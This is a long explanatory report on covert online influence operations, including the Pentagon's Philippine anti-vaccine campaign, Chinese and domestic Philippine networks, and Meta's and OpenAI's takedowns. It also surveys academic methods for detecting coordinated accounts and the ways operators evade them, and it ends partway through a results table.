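While InfinitUs was setting up "Vince", the US military was also impersonating Filipinos. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) describes an operation that ran from spring 2020 to mid-2021 and aimed to make people distrust the masks, test kits and vaccines supplied by China. Reuters found at least 300 accounts on X that matched descriptions from former US military officials. Almost all were created in the summer of 2020, and they centred on a Tagalog slogan meaning "China is the virus". In March 2021, China's Sinovac became the first COVID-19 vaccine available in the Philippines.

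Military personnel and contractors ran the accounts from an air force base in Tampa, Florida. An internal Pentagon review later concluded that the main contractor, the American company General Dynamics IT, had done too little to hide where the accounts came from, and that commanders had not kept enough control over their contractors. In February 2024 the company won a $493 million contract to continue providing clandestine influence services. Reuters describes no Filipino firm in the campaign, which is the most important difference from the InfinitUs case for detection. Former officials told the reporters, however, that from about 2010 the military had used fake accounts to spread the messages of sympathetic local voices, whom the US government often paid in secret. InfinitUs's profiles later spread the work of Filipino writers in much the same way.

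The lack of a local intermediary made the accounts easier to find. In the summer of 2020, Facebook told the Pentagon that its staff had easily identified the military's fake accounts. In a related campaign aimed at the Middle East and Central Asia, X used internet addresses and browser data to trace more than 150 accounts to Tampa. But the military asked Facebook to leave its accounts up because it used many of them for counterterrorism, and some stayed up. The anti-vaccine posts continued into 2021, until the White House ordered the military to stop. X removed the 300 Philippine accounts only after Reuters asked about them.

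Reuters could not establish how many people saw the posts or whether anyone refused a vaccine because of them. By June 2021 the Philippines had fully vaccinated only 2.1 million of its 114 million people, but doses were scarce and Filipinos were already wary of vaccines after a 2016 dengue vaccination programme alarmed the public. The Defense Department admitted the campaign to the Philippine government in a document dated 25 June 2024, according to Interaksyon's *U.S. told Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024). Duterte's former spokesman recounted the document on a podcast. The Express Tribune quotes passages in which the department conceded "some missteps" and said it had improved its oversight since 2022.

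More recent Pentagon-linked work relies on advertising. In *Fewer Bots, More Ads*, DiResta (2026) found that General Dynamics IT was running Google ads for seven news-style websites, one of which publishes in Tagalog among other languages. The sites seem to reach readers through paid ads instead of fake personas, so anyone can look up the contractor in Google's public advertising records. DiResta notes that the ads do not prove who commissions or edits the articles.

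### The embassy and its critics

Both InfinitUs's profiles and the American ones were fake. The harder cases are Filipinos who post under their own names and take positions that suit Beijing. In March 2025 several vloggers who support the Duterte family told a congressional hearing that they had attended a Chinese-funded seminar two years earlier. China's state broadcasting regulator ran the two-week seminar in Beijing. The journalist Regine Cabato's guide to recognising pro-China propaganda, published by PCIJ that October, uses some of these vloggers as examples.

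The guide consists of five questions about content, including whether someone repeats Beijing's territorial claims, whether they attack the United States but never China, and whether they accuse China's critics of racism. Cabato acknowledges that it is hard to know whether such influencers act on their own, work for political clients or simply earn advertising money, and that attending a seminar doesn't make anyone a foreign agent. Her test is whether a post works as propaganda, "whether deliberately or not". That is a reasonable aim for a guide to reading critically, but a sincere Filipino opponent of US bases could fail the test without being paid. The questions can't identify a paid intermediary, and Cabato doesn't claim they can.

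PCIJ released the guide as a video on 21 February 2026, and it spread widely. Four days later the embassy's deputy spokesperson, Guo Wei, asked on Facebook whose interests the centre served, pointing to its grants from the National Endowment for Democracy, a Washington nonprofit funded mostly by the US Congress. He repeated the attack on 27 February. PCIJ replied that it has several funders and has guarded its independence since 1989. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Chinese Embassy attacks Philippine outlet online over pro-Beijing propaganda investigation* (2026) calls on the embassy to stop its attacks. Cabato told the committee that she had faced a great deal of sexist abuse.

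Guo's argument and the suspicion about the award winners are both based on someone taking foreign money and holding views that suit the donor. Unlike InfinitUs, PCIJ talks openly about its donors and publishes under its own name. A method that looked only for foreign payment would flag both.

In April 2026 PCIJ published its own study of how the embassy's posts spread. Guo's first attack went up just before midnight, and within two hours 107 accounts with nearly three million combined followers had shared it, starting with well-known pro-Duterte influencers. Democracy.Net.PH, a Philippine internet-rights group, then assessed more than 640 Facebook accounts that had engaged with the embassy's attacks. It judged 219 of them, about a third, to have a medium to high likelihood of being fake. The signs included names that didn't match the account's web address, few original photographs, and long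 gaps in activity followed by bursts. Some accounts posted around the clock or at one-minute intervals.

PCIJ concluded that a coordinated network had amplified the embassy. Its evidence for fake accounts is reasonable, particularly the round-the-clock posting, which suggests automation or people working in shifts. The evidence for coordination is weaker, because followers of the same few influencers see the same post at about the same time, and 107 shares in two hours is not many for influencers with an audience of millions. The analysts had no list of confirmed fakes to check their judgements against, and PCIJ was investigating an attack on itself. PCIJ found no payment or instruction from the embassy.

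Democracy.Net.PH rated 128 accounts as highly likely to be fake, but just over 20 of them had posted comments criticising the embassy. This counts against the simplest explanation, that all 128 worked for the same client. The critical accounts may have belonged to real people whom the analysts misjudged, or they may have been fakes working for someone else. Competing operations are plausible in the Philippines. Two months later, DFRLab's *Two coordinated networks, one domestic, one foreign* (2026) documented a Chinese and a Filipino operation commenting on the same Facebook pages, with an account from one replying to an account from the other.

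## How platforms and AI companies find these operations

Leaked papers exposed InfinitUs, but companies also find covert campaigns by searching their own records. Meta can see which phone opens an account and which card pays for its ads. OpenAI can see what users ask ChatGPT to write. Clients who hire real residents avoid leaving much of the evidence Meta looks for. OpenAI's evidence doesn't depend on where anyone lives, but it exists only if someone in the operation uses ChatGPT.

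### From a lead to a takedown

An investigation starts with a lead, which can come from many sources. Meta found the freelancers who ran pro-Russian Pages in Africa while looking into suspicious activity in the region, with help from a report by VIGINUM, the French government's agency against foreign digital interference. Reuters supplied the lead on InfinitUs. AI companies now supply leads too. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" in Israel. After OpenAI shared information with Meta, Meta found 7 Facebook accounts, 9 Pages and 8 Instagram accounts belonging to the same operation.

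Investigators next look for other accounts under the same control. Meta publishes little about how it does this, but its descriptions of how operators try to avoid detection suggest that it compares internet addresses, devices and phone numbers. One Iranian network aimed at African countries used proxy addresses, which hide where a connection comes from, and devices that had not been used for other accounts. Another kept separate staff and devices for each of its brands. A Russian network registered accounts with phone numbers from the countries where its personas claimed to live.

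Suppose an investigator starts with one fake profile that administers a Page. The Page has two other administrators, one of whom uses a phone that was also used to open six more profiles. The card that paid for the Page's advertisements also paid for advertisements on four other Pages. The investigator now has nine profiles and five Pages to examine. Any single link can mislead, because families share phones and colleagues share an office connection. If the first profile belongs to a marketing agency, the company card will also lead to the Pages of the agency's honest clients, such as a bakery. A link is therefore a reason to examine an account, but investigators need more evidence before they treat the account as part of the operation.

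Some of the evidence that exposes an operation is found outside the platform. Meta has tracked an Iranian operation that researchers call Endless Mayfly since 2018. Its websites reused the same analytics tags, plugins and footer layouts, and in early 2024 many of them moved to new hosting addresses at the same time. The operators were apparently trying to evade investigators, but the timing showed that the sites were connected. The combination of features was rare enough on the public web to lead Meta to an Iranian web designer who had run a core part of the network Meta removed in 2018.

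The platform then decides whether the activity broke its policy, based on coordination and false identity. Who paid for it is a separate finding, which Meta words cautiously. It reports "links to individuals" in a country, or freelancers "likely working on behalf of" someone there. It seldom publishes the evidence for these statements, so readers have to trust its judgement.

Meta tries to remove a whole network, along with its advertisements, and then watches for attempts to return, which are common. Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that Meta first exposed in 2022, went quiet in late January 2026 and came back in March with a new target, Hungary, ahead of its election. Meta now says that disruption raises an operator's costs but rarely ends the threat. Replacement accounts are also easy to buy. Meta's report describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, probably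 to sell once they were old enough to look genuine.

The last step is publication. Meta used to report quarterly and now does so twice a year, with a list of technical indicators for other investigators. Google began a quarterly bulletin in 2020 that counts the YouTube channels it has closed in each campaign, and TikTok has published similar lists of networks with their follower counts. Twitter went furthest, releasing the posts of removed accounts from 2018 so that outsiders could study the operations, but it stopped after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. The other companies' lists give each network's size and origin, so outsiders can count operations but cannot check the reasoning behind a removal.

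### Signals that survive a local hire

Hiring locals weakens some of these signals more than others. The table compares a foreign operator, a local firm such as InfinitUs, and a resident who is paid to post under her own name.

| Signal | Foreign operator posing as a local | Local firm running invented personas | Resident posting under her own name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login location | Wrong country, unless a proxy hides it | Right country | Right country |
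| Shared devices and administrators | Connect the fake accounts | Connect the fake accounts, and perhaps honest clients | Nothing to connect |
| Account age and identity | New or bought, and false | New or bought, and false | Old and genuine |
| Advertising payments | May point abroad | May point to the firm | None, unless she buys advertisements |
| Same wording or timing as other accounts | Often | Often | Only if the client sends several people the same material |
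| Instructions and fees | Usually off the platform | Usually off the platform | Usually off the platform |

Shared devices and administrators provide most of the evidence for identifying a local firm. For a paid resident, almost the only evidence is similarity to other people's posts, and a client can avoid that by letting everyone write in their own style, as the Philippine influencer who recruited ten colleagues for a hashtag did.

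Payment records are of limited help. The African freelancers paid for their advertisements in South African rand and Nigerian naira, which are local currencies, and in US dollars, which freelancers all over the world earn. A currency that doesn't match the campaign's target country can be more useful evidence. The network promoting the Burke Institute aimed mainly at France, yet it paid for some of its advertising in Guatemalan quetzals. Even so, the operators could simply have bought somebody else's advertising account.

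Some platforms now show readers part of the location data. Facebook lists the countries from which people manage a Page, and in November 2025 X began to show the country or region where it believes an account is based. Such labels would help expose a Page that poses as an Angolan newsroom but has managers in Nigeria. They would not expose InfinitUs, whose staff worked in Makati, and might even reassure a suspicious reader. A determined foreign operator can also get around them. One Iranian network that posed as American activists and students connected only through IP addresses in the United States and Canada.

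The location labels can also cast suspicion on sincere people. Millions of Filipinos work abroad, and a nurse in Riyadh who argues about Philippine politics would appear to be posting from Saudi Arabia. Readers can't tell from the label who, if anyone, is paying her.

### Three Philippine networks

Facebook's best-known removals in the Philippines all involved false identities, which is why the company could act. In March 2019 it took down 200 Pages, Groups and accounts that it linked to a network organised by Nic Gabunada, who had managed social media for Duterte's 2016 campaign. About 3.6 million accounts followed at least one of the Pages. The network had spent around $59,000 on advertising since 2014, in pesos, US dollars and Saudi riyals. The riyals prove little about who funded the network, since many Filipinos work in Saudi Arabia.

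Unusually, Facebook named the organiser in its announcement, but it did not name a client or say that Duterte had paid for or known about the network. An investigator can use login and administrator data to establish who runs a set of Pages, but the conversations and payments that would show whether that person is acting for a politician may have left no trace on Facebook.

On 22 September 2020 Facebook removed two networks that posted about Philippine politics. One originated in China, and its operators used fake accounts to pose as locals. They supported Duterte and also wrote about the South China Sea, overseas Filipino workers and a possible presidential run by his daughter Sara. The other was domestic, and Facebook said it had found links to the Philippine military and police. Its posts criticised communists, youth activists and the opposition. Civil society groups in the Philippines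 had flagged part of this network.

The Chinese case rested largely on location, which left outsiders less to dispute than the domestic case did. In the domestic case, everyone involved was where they appeared to be, so the finding depended on who controlled the fake accounts. The armed forces denied running them and asked Facebook to restore a Page called Hands Off Our Children, which they described as the work of parents whose children had joined the insurgency. Facebook did not publish its evidence, so nobody outside the company could settle the dispute from public information.

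InfinitUs put "Vince Dimaano" and several other personas online in the same autumn as the removal of the accounts run from China. A client that had just lost those accounts would have had a good reason to hire a firm in Makati, but no published evidence connects the two operations, and the personas may have been planned long before September.

### Real freelancers and a central script

The freelancers Meta described in December 2025 were a harder problem because they used their own accounts. They worked independently of one another, mainly in eight countries. Their undeclared political advertisements typically ran in several African countries at once and attacked partnerships with France and the United States.

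Meta inferred from the advertisements that freelancers in different countries were working for the same client. They ran the same text, or a slightly altered version, often within two days of each other. They also disguised sensitive words in the same ways, writing "4ng0la", "uk_ra_ine" and "fr@nce" to get past automated filters. Some established media Pages that sold advertising space carried messages with the same themes and odd spellings. Meta concluded that the freelancers were probably receiving central instructions outside its platform.

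Two strangers might both write "fr@nce", but they are unlikely to repeatedly run near-identical advertisements within the same two days in several countries. Such advertisements are therefore reasonable evidence of a shared source. They do not identify the source, because an advertising agency with one client, or a political movement that sent its members material to post, would produce the same pattern. Meta says the freelancers were "likely" working for people in Russia, but does not explain what connects them to Russia beyond the subject matter.

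The second campaign was smaller and easier to connect to a sponsor. The freelancer in Cameroon ran two French-language brands, Allô Afrique and Derniere Minute, which also appeared on Telegram, TikTok and X. The brands sometimes shared RT-branded material, and some of their videos featured RT employees without mentioning where they worked. An attentive viewer could have recognised a presenter, but the advertisements in the larger campaign gave no such clue. Meta also linked the second campaign to an operation it had removed in November 2023.

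The published figures put these networks beside the Philippine ones and two from Meta's August 2026 report.

| Network and year of report | Removed | Accounts following its Pages | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organised by Nic Gabunada, 2019 | 110 Facebook accounts, 67 Pages, 20 Groups, 3 Instagram accounts | 3.6 million | $59,000 |
| From China, 2020 | 155 Facebook accounts, 11 Pages, 9 Groups, 6 Instagram accounts | 133,000 | $60 |
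| Linked to Philippine military and police, 2020 | 57 Facebook accounts, 31 Pages, 20 Instagram accounts | 276,000 | $1,100 |
| Freelancers in several African countries, 2025 | 67 Facebook accounts, 70 Pages, 2 Groups | 621,400 | $107,300 |
| Freelancer in Cameroon, 2025 | 10 Facebook accounts, 2 Pages, 9 Instagram accounts | 20,800 | None reported |
| From France and Spain, 2026 | 8 Facebook accounts, 24 Pages, 6 Instagram accounts | 184,200 | $21,400 |
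| Israeli influence-for-hire network, 2026 | 215 Facebook accounts, 4 Pages, 1,044 Instagram accounts | 32,500 | $100 |

The African figures do not prove that local managers win larger audiences. In the same report, a network run from Russia and aimed at Moldova had 146 followers, but it had spent only $24 on advertisements, less than one four-thousandth of the freelancers' budget, so money alone could explain much of the difference. Follower counts also don't measure how many people read a Page or believed it, and some followers may be fake.

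The French and Spanish network, which also used freelancers probably working for Russians, shows how operators adapt to advertising rules. According to Meta, it ran patriotic advertisements with no political content to build an audience, then put its political messages in ordinary posts, which cost nothing and need no declaration. The network was exposed because some of its profiles were fake and its advertisements used the same images as other known Russian operations at the same time.

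Meta assessed that the Israeli network worked for several clients, with material for countries as different as Togo and Australia. In what its operators called the "Mother-Child" method, a main account posted as a local news source or activist, and clusters of automated accounts used AI to write relevant comments under its posts. Meta does not identify the clients. The firm used the same tactics in every country, which made it easier to recognise but gave little indication of who had hired it for any given campaign.

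Every network in the August 2026 report used generative AI in some form. Meta says it still found them through behaviour, technical indicators and network analysis, because fluent text does not hide a shared device. These methods work against firms that manage many accounts, but a resident with one account has no such network to find.

Fake personas remain common even among operators who live in the country they are trying to influence. Meta's March 2026 report, which covers removals in the last quarter of 2025, describes a domestic Pakistani operation that built its own websites and promoted them through Pages and personas with stolen pictures. The operators had the right location and language because they lived in Pakistan, but they still needed to seem more numerous than they were, and the fake personas they used to do this broke Meta's rules.

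### What the rule leaves out

The gap in Meta's policy is narrower than it first looks. The easiest way to see it is to change one fact at a time about the woman with the ten-year-old account who takes a monthly fee.

If the client asks her to run a Page that poses as an independent newsroom, the Page's identity is false even though her own profile is genuine, and a network of such Pages can break the rule. If she buys political advertisements without declaring them, she also breaks the advertising rules. The African freelancers had run such Pages and bought undeclared political advertisements.

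If she posts the client's arguments on her own profile, and twenty other residents do the same for the same agency, the posts are coordinated but still aren't CIB, because every name is real. Meta's branded content rules require creators to label posts that a business partner has paid them for. But the label appears only if the creator admits the payment or Meta finds out about it, and the agency may have arranged the fee on Viber and paid it by bank transfer, outside Meta's platforms.

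Meta could widen the rule to cover hidden payment. But it mostly lacks evidence of such payments, so it would have to guess from the content and timing of posts, an approach it rejected in 2017. A wider rule would also cover the Philippine civil society groups that secretly paid for fact-checks, though that may be the right outcome, since the influencers involved misled their followers too.

The case for leaving the rule alone gets weaker if clients respond to it. Meta expects influence operations to use paid intermediaries more as platforms get better at finding fake accounts. In its December 2025 report, it responds by warning freelancers to look harder at who is hiring them, so that they don't lose their legitimate income. The warning could help people who have been deceived, but it does nothing about an agency whose managers know who the client is. A freelancer who asks will probably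 hear the name of another front company.

### What an AI company can see

If someone writes a Facebook post with ChatGPT, OpenAI has both the request and the result but, unlike Facebook, cannot see who reads the post or which phone published it. Its investigators can search public platforms for the same text and trace connections from the accounts that posted it.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Chinese operation, which it named "Sneer Review", that wrote comments in English, Chinese and Urdu. The operators used ChatGPT to produce 220 comments on a TikTok video smearing Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist who had criticised Chinese investments. The video showed 199 comments. On TikTok, these came from many accounts with names in several languages, but OpenAI could see that most of them probably came from one source.

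The same users asked ChatGPT to draft a performance review of their work. The review described how they had built the operation, including the instruction to log in to each account and check that it still worked. These procedures closely matched what OpenAI found on social media. One user also said they worked for the Chinese Propaganda Department, which OpenAI reported but had no independent evidence for.

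OpenAI's Philippine case, "High Five", looks much like InfinitUs but promoted a domestic cause. OpenAI linked the accounts to Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company in the Philippines. Staff used ChatGPT to analyse posts about politics, especially those involving President Marcos, and to suggest themes for replies. They then had it write large batches of comments on each theme, most of them ten words or fewer, in English and Taglish, a mix of Tagalog and English. The comments praised Marcos or mocked Vice President Sara Duterte, whom some called "Princess Fiona", perhaps after the character in *Shrek*.

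Five TikTok channels, which seem to have started in mid-February 2025, posted the same videos with different captions. Dozens of other accounts, which had no videos and at most ten followers each, commented on them. On Facebook, the comments on mainstream outlets' news reports came from profiles that typically had no friends and seemed to date from December 2024.

A platform could have found these accounts without OpenAI's help, since empty profiles that only post comments are a familiar sign of a fake network. OpenAI added information about the business behind them. The firm had also used ChatGPT to write ordinary commercial marketing and sales pitches that described the five channels as a campaign to promote the president's agenda. OpenAI took this as a sign of a PR firm with several clients, but did not say who was paying for the political work. The praise for Marcos suggests a client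 on his side, who could be someone on his staff, an ally or a wealthy supporter. The pitches might also have been advertising for clients the firm hoped to win.

The campaign achieved little. The operators wanted to flood comment sections, but they generated only several hundred comments for one ABS-CBN post that received about 23,000. Most of the comments OpenAI found had no likes, shares or replies. The TikTok channels had between 6,000 and 12,000 followers each, and their videos' views ranged from fewer than 100 to more than a million, though fake activity makes those figures unreliable. After OpenAI banned the accounts, the operators appear to have tried to come back several times.

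### Dark Clark

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI reported a case in which the local participants were real and mostly wrote their own material. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls it "Dark Clark", after Mia Clark, a persona the operators invented. The ChatGPT users involved wrote mainly in Russian and appeared to be in Russia. OpenAI does not offer its service there, so they connected through VPNs. Much of their work aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, and some aimed to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia.

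"Mia Clark" ran the Social Research Center, which described itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and on India's relations with the region. The operators used the name to hire researchers, pay their salaries and direct their work, according to Lautman (2026) in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*. The centre published more than 60 articles, many of them original research, and its staff interviewed experts and compiled reports. OpenAI concluded that the staff did not know they were working for a Russian operation, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

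Probably no test of the Social Research Center's public output would have exposed it. The employer was false, but the researchers were real people in the right countries doing genuine work, so checks for fake profiles, copied text or AI writing would have found little. The Burke Institute was easier to expose because it had published copied research and put academics' names on articles they hadn't written, and any of those academics could have complained.

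The operators exposed themselves by using ChatGPT for office work, mainly writing reports for an unidentified superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material. The minority of fakes they made with it included supposed leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of these fakes circulated widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that trying to save effort had helped get these "Russian underlings" caught.

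One report described the operators' claim that in May 2026 they had used a fake address resembling the Lima regional education authority's to tell schools in Peru to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera. Bandera is a hero to some Ukrainian nationalists, but many Poles revile him because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. The operators told their superior that some schools had complied and sent back photographs. A Peruvian news outlet did report one such event. A Polish report about it then led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest barring people who professed support for Bandera.

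OpenAI placed the operation in Category 5 of the Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation's material spreads from 1 to 6, because of a single public response from one politician. High Five had reached Category 2, and OpenAI had never before disrupted a Category 5 operation. The rating doesn't show that anyone in Peru or Poland changed their mind about Ukraine.

OpenAI had checked that the press stories existed, which mattered because the reports were unreliable. The operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). InfinitUs had the same incentive to exaggerate in its reports to the Chinese embassy.

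The exaggeration also weakens the most interesting clue to who ran the operation. The operators claimed credit for activities that others had linked to Politology, a network descended from the influence business of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late founder of the Wagner mercenary group. One was a fabricated story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. The operators also repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and Wagner. Both behaviors would fit people who worked for Politology, but they would equally fit a rival group that had read about its work and wanted to impress a superior. OpenAI said the evidence suggested a connection but did not attribute the campaign to Politology.

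The Iranian operation in the same report leaves a similar gap. Someone used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the US-Iran conflict and pitched them to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. Nearly 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. OpenAI thought the work looked like a commercial firm's campaign for a client, but it could not identify the firm or tell from the drafts and pitches who had ordered them.

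These methods work only if operators use the company's product. CyberScoop reported on a Chinese operation in which OpenAI found evidence of only one ChatGPT account. Reports the user uploaded pointed to hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts on different platforms, and the operation also ran Chinese AI models locally. ChatGPT refused a request concerning Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, but weeks later the user's prompts indicated that the operation had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

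## Finding coordinated groups from public posts

Academics, journalists and fact-checkers can usually see only what each account posted publicly and when, so most of them look for groups of accounts that act alike more often than strangers would. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) surveys this work, and its 2026 version covers 125 papers. Almost all the papers that study networks of accounts follow the same few steps.

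### The basic algorithm

The researcher starts with a table that lists an account, an action, the object of the action and a time in each row, such as "account A shared link 1 at 10:49". Many researchers then keep only the most active accounts, because a small share of users produces most of the activity and comparing every pair of accounts takes a lot of computation. For example, 10,000 accounts make about 50 million pairs.

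Next comes the comparison. Two accounts perform a co-action when they act on the same object, such as a link, a hashtag or a post that both repost. They need not follow each other or ever have exchanged a word, so the method can connect accounts whose operators hide their relationship. Counting co-actions is the simplest measure, but it favours accounts that post a lot. Cosine similarity corrects for this. In its simplest form, it divides the number of objects two accounts have in common by the square root of the product of their totals:

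similarity = (objects in common) / √(A's objects × B's objects)

Suppose account A shares links 1, 2, 3 and 4, account B shares links 1, 2, 3 and 5, and account C shares links 1 and 6. A and B have three of their four links in common, so they score 3 / √(4 × 4) = 0.75. A and C have only one link in common, so they score 1 / √(4 × 2), or about 0.35, as do B and C.

The researcher sets a threshold and discards every pair below it. At 0.7, the link between A and B remains and C drops out. At 0.3, all three accounts stay connected. The remaining pairs form a coordination network, and a clustering program divides it into groups whose members are more strongly linked to one another than to other accounts. A person then reads the posts and profiles in each group and decides whether it is a covert campaign, a fan club or a newsroom.

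That last step matters because two loyal readers of one news page can have the same similarity score as A and B. If each shares four of the page's stories in a week and they have three in common, their similarity is 0.75.

Many researchers reduce this problem by giving popular objects less weight, a method called TF-IDF. One common version weights each link by the logarithm of the total number of accounts divided by the number that shared it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 accounts, including A and B, shared each of links 1, 2 and 3, while only A shared link 4 and only B shared link 5. With base-10 logarithms, the common links weigh 1 each and the rare ones 3, so the similarity of A and B falls from 0.75 to 0.25. This protects readers of a national newspaper, but it can make readers of an obscure page, such as two parishioners who share the same church newsletter, look more coordinated. If A and B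 were the only accounts to share links 1, 2 and 3, and links 4 and 5 were popular stories shared by 100 accounts each, their similarity would rise from 0.75 to 0.96.

### Twenty-five accounts in four minutes

Some campaigns are so crude that none of these choices matters. Balbedina (2025) reported for the Philippine fact-checking site PressOne.PH that, on 11 November 2024, 25 accounts on X posted the same caption, "#Marcos,Drug Abuser#", with the same screenshot from a fake video of President Marcos taking drugs. All the posts went up between 10:49 and 10:53 a.m., shortly after Marcos signed the maritime laws that Barbers had championed.

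X had suspended 24 of the accounts by January 2025. Those 24 were created in September 2024, and each had posted only the same three pieces of content, all within an hour. Every pair would score 1, the maximum, so any threshold would keep them together. PressOne.PH kept looking for similar posts and had counted 223 accounts and 3,458 posts by April 2025.

The same network also shared two genuine news reports about Vice President Sara Duterte, from Rappler and Philstar. A method based only on links would have connected the fake accounts to ordinary people who shared those articles. The identical caption and screenshot are much better evidence, because few strangers would post both within four minutes.

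### Choosing the time window

Researchers often count a co-action only if both accounts act within a set time window. The studies in the survey use windows from one second to a week. For the X accounts above, a five-minute window would catch every pair, while a ten-second window would miss most.

In *Setting the clock*, Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026) tested seven time windows, between ten seconds and one day, on reposts from 14 known operations. With the shortest windows, groups in which operation accounts were a majority often contained almost no other accounts. Longer windows brought in more ordinary users who had reposted the same popular material.

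The best window length depended on the campaign. In an operation from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates and another from Ghana and Nigeria, coordinated groups appeared in more than 80% of even the short windows. In an Armenian operation and one of the two Venezuelan ones, they almost never did, and a researcher would have needed a longer window to find them. Overlapping consecutive windows, so that a boundary doesn't separate a pair of posts, made little difference.

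Someone hunting for an unknown campaign cannot tell in advance which kind it is. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, avoid a fixed window by letting the value of a co-action fade with time. Each match adds

e^(−β × gap) / (n − 1)

to the tie between two accounts, where the gap is the time between their actions, n is the number of accounts that acted on that object, and β sets the speed of fading. If 11 accounts used a hashtag and β is 0.1 per minute, two uses two minutes apart add 0.08, and two uses an hour apart add practically nothing. The researchers choose a separate β for each kind of action, taking the value that divides the network most clearly into groups. This removes one guess, but it assumes that the clearest groups are the interesting ones.

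### Combining actions, platforms and wording

Accounts in an operation may repost together one week and use the same hashtags the next. *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Cresci and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of combining several kinds of action on two Twitter datasets. A researcher can analyse each kind separately, merge them into one network, or keep a layer for each kind and search for groups across the layers. Merging lost many of the groups that separate analysis found, while the layered network kept nearly all of them and revealed others. Requiring accounts to match on every kind of action leaves only the most tightly coordinated ones.

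Separate layers also make evasion harder, because likes in one layer don't dilute the evidence from hashtags in another. In a single combined network, an operator can hide a repeated hashtag among thousands of random likes.

Links can connect accounts across platforms because a web address stays the same wherever someone posts it. Internews described a domestic Philippine pattern in which a vlogger's YouTube video spreads through obscure websites and then Facebook accounts. A researcher who can collect data from all three can use the video's address as the shared object that connects them. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026) cites earlier work that found this kind of coordination on X and YouTube, where accounts spread links to suspicious websites and promoted particular accounts.

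Text is harder to match because changing one word defeats an exact comparison. Researchers can instead measure how many words or runs of characters two posts share, and treat posts above a set level as equal. That still fails after a thorough rewrite or a translation. The more robust option is to use a language model to convert each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and compare the lists using cosine similarity. An English post and its Russian translation can score close to 1, but so can posts by two people who independently hold the same opinion.

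### Testing on 26 known operations

To test these methods, researchers need accounts known to belong to an operation and accounts believed not to. Twitter supplied the first kind, releasing more than 141 datasets on operations from 21 countries, according to *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023). *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote and colleagues, 2024) covers 26 of these operations and adds a comparison group for each, but none of the 26 is Philippine.

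The comparison groups consist of accounts that used the same hashtags as an operation's accounts on the same days. For example, if an operation's account used #election on 10 September 2019, the control group includes other accounts found using #election that day, with up to 100 of each account's posts from that date. In total, there are about 303,000 control accounts with more than 13 million posts. The operations range from five accounts, in one of the Russian cases, to 3,658 in a case from the United Arab Emirates.

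Choosing controls by topic and date is sensible, because separating political trolls from people who post about gardening would be too easy a test. But Seckin and colleagues point out several weaknesses. Popular hashtags attract unusually busy accounts. Some controls may be spammers working together, and correctly detecting them counts as a false alarm. The operations' records can span years, while those of a typical control cover a much shorter period.

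The share of accounts that belong to the operation is also unrealistically high, at about a quarter in the United Arab Emirates case, so the same method would be much less precise on a real platform.

Iannucci and colleagues ran 20 methods, 15 existing ones and five versions of their own, on these 26 operations. Where a method produced several groups, they scored the one that best matched the operation. The best median F1 score was 0.39, for a method that connects accounts using the same hashtag within five minutes. A method would also score 0.39 if 90% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the operation (precision) but it found only 25% of the operation's accounts (recall). Even 0.39 is generous, because someone investigating an unknown campaign could not check which group matched best.

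Results for individual operations varied widely. The hashtag method had a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.79 on a Cuban operation. On one of the two Chinese operations, its precision was 0.90 but its recall was 0.05. Comparing the text of posts found 71% of the accounts in that Chinese operation, but about 99 of every 100 accounts it flagged were controls.

The researchers' own layered method ranked first on a measure that favors large groups made up mostly of operation accounts, which an analyst with limited time would want. But it often found only a small part of the operation.

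The scores have since improved. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, reached a median of 0.62 by looking at reposts of the same post. Their method had to be given the group's size in advance. They also warn that the way Seckin and colleagues sampled the controls may make operations look easier to separate than they are.

### When every post is different

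The benchmark consists of old Twitter campaigns, some of which used copied and pasted text. Language models make it easy to give every account its own wording. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, October 2026) tested how well detectors work when wording varies in this way by planting its own campaigns in real data.

Researchers collected about 1.07 million messages that 195 public Telegram channels, most of which cover war and geopolitics, posted between March and August 2025. They inserted 5, 10 or 20 invented channels into copies of this data. Each invented channel published ten ordinary posts a day in the style of a real channel, plus one or four posts a day pushing a fictional story. Because the researchers had written the campaigns, they knew which channels took part.

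Each detector was measured by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen campaign channel a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| What the detector compares | Campaign it catches | AUC | What the operator changes | New AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts | 1.00 | Each channel rewords the post | 0.36–0.53 |
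| Shared links | Posts with the same link | 1.00 | Drops the link | About chance |
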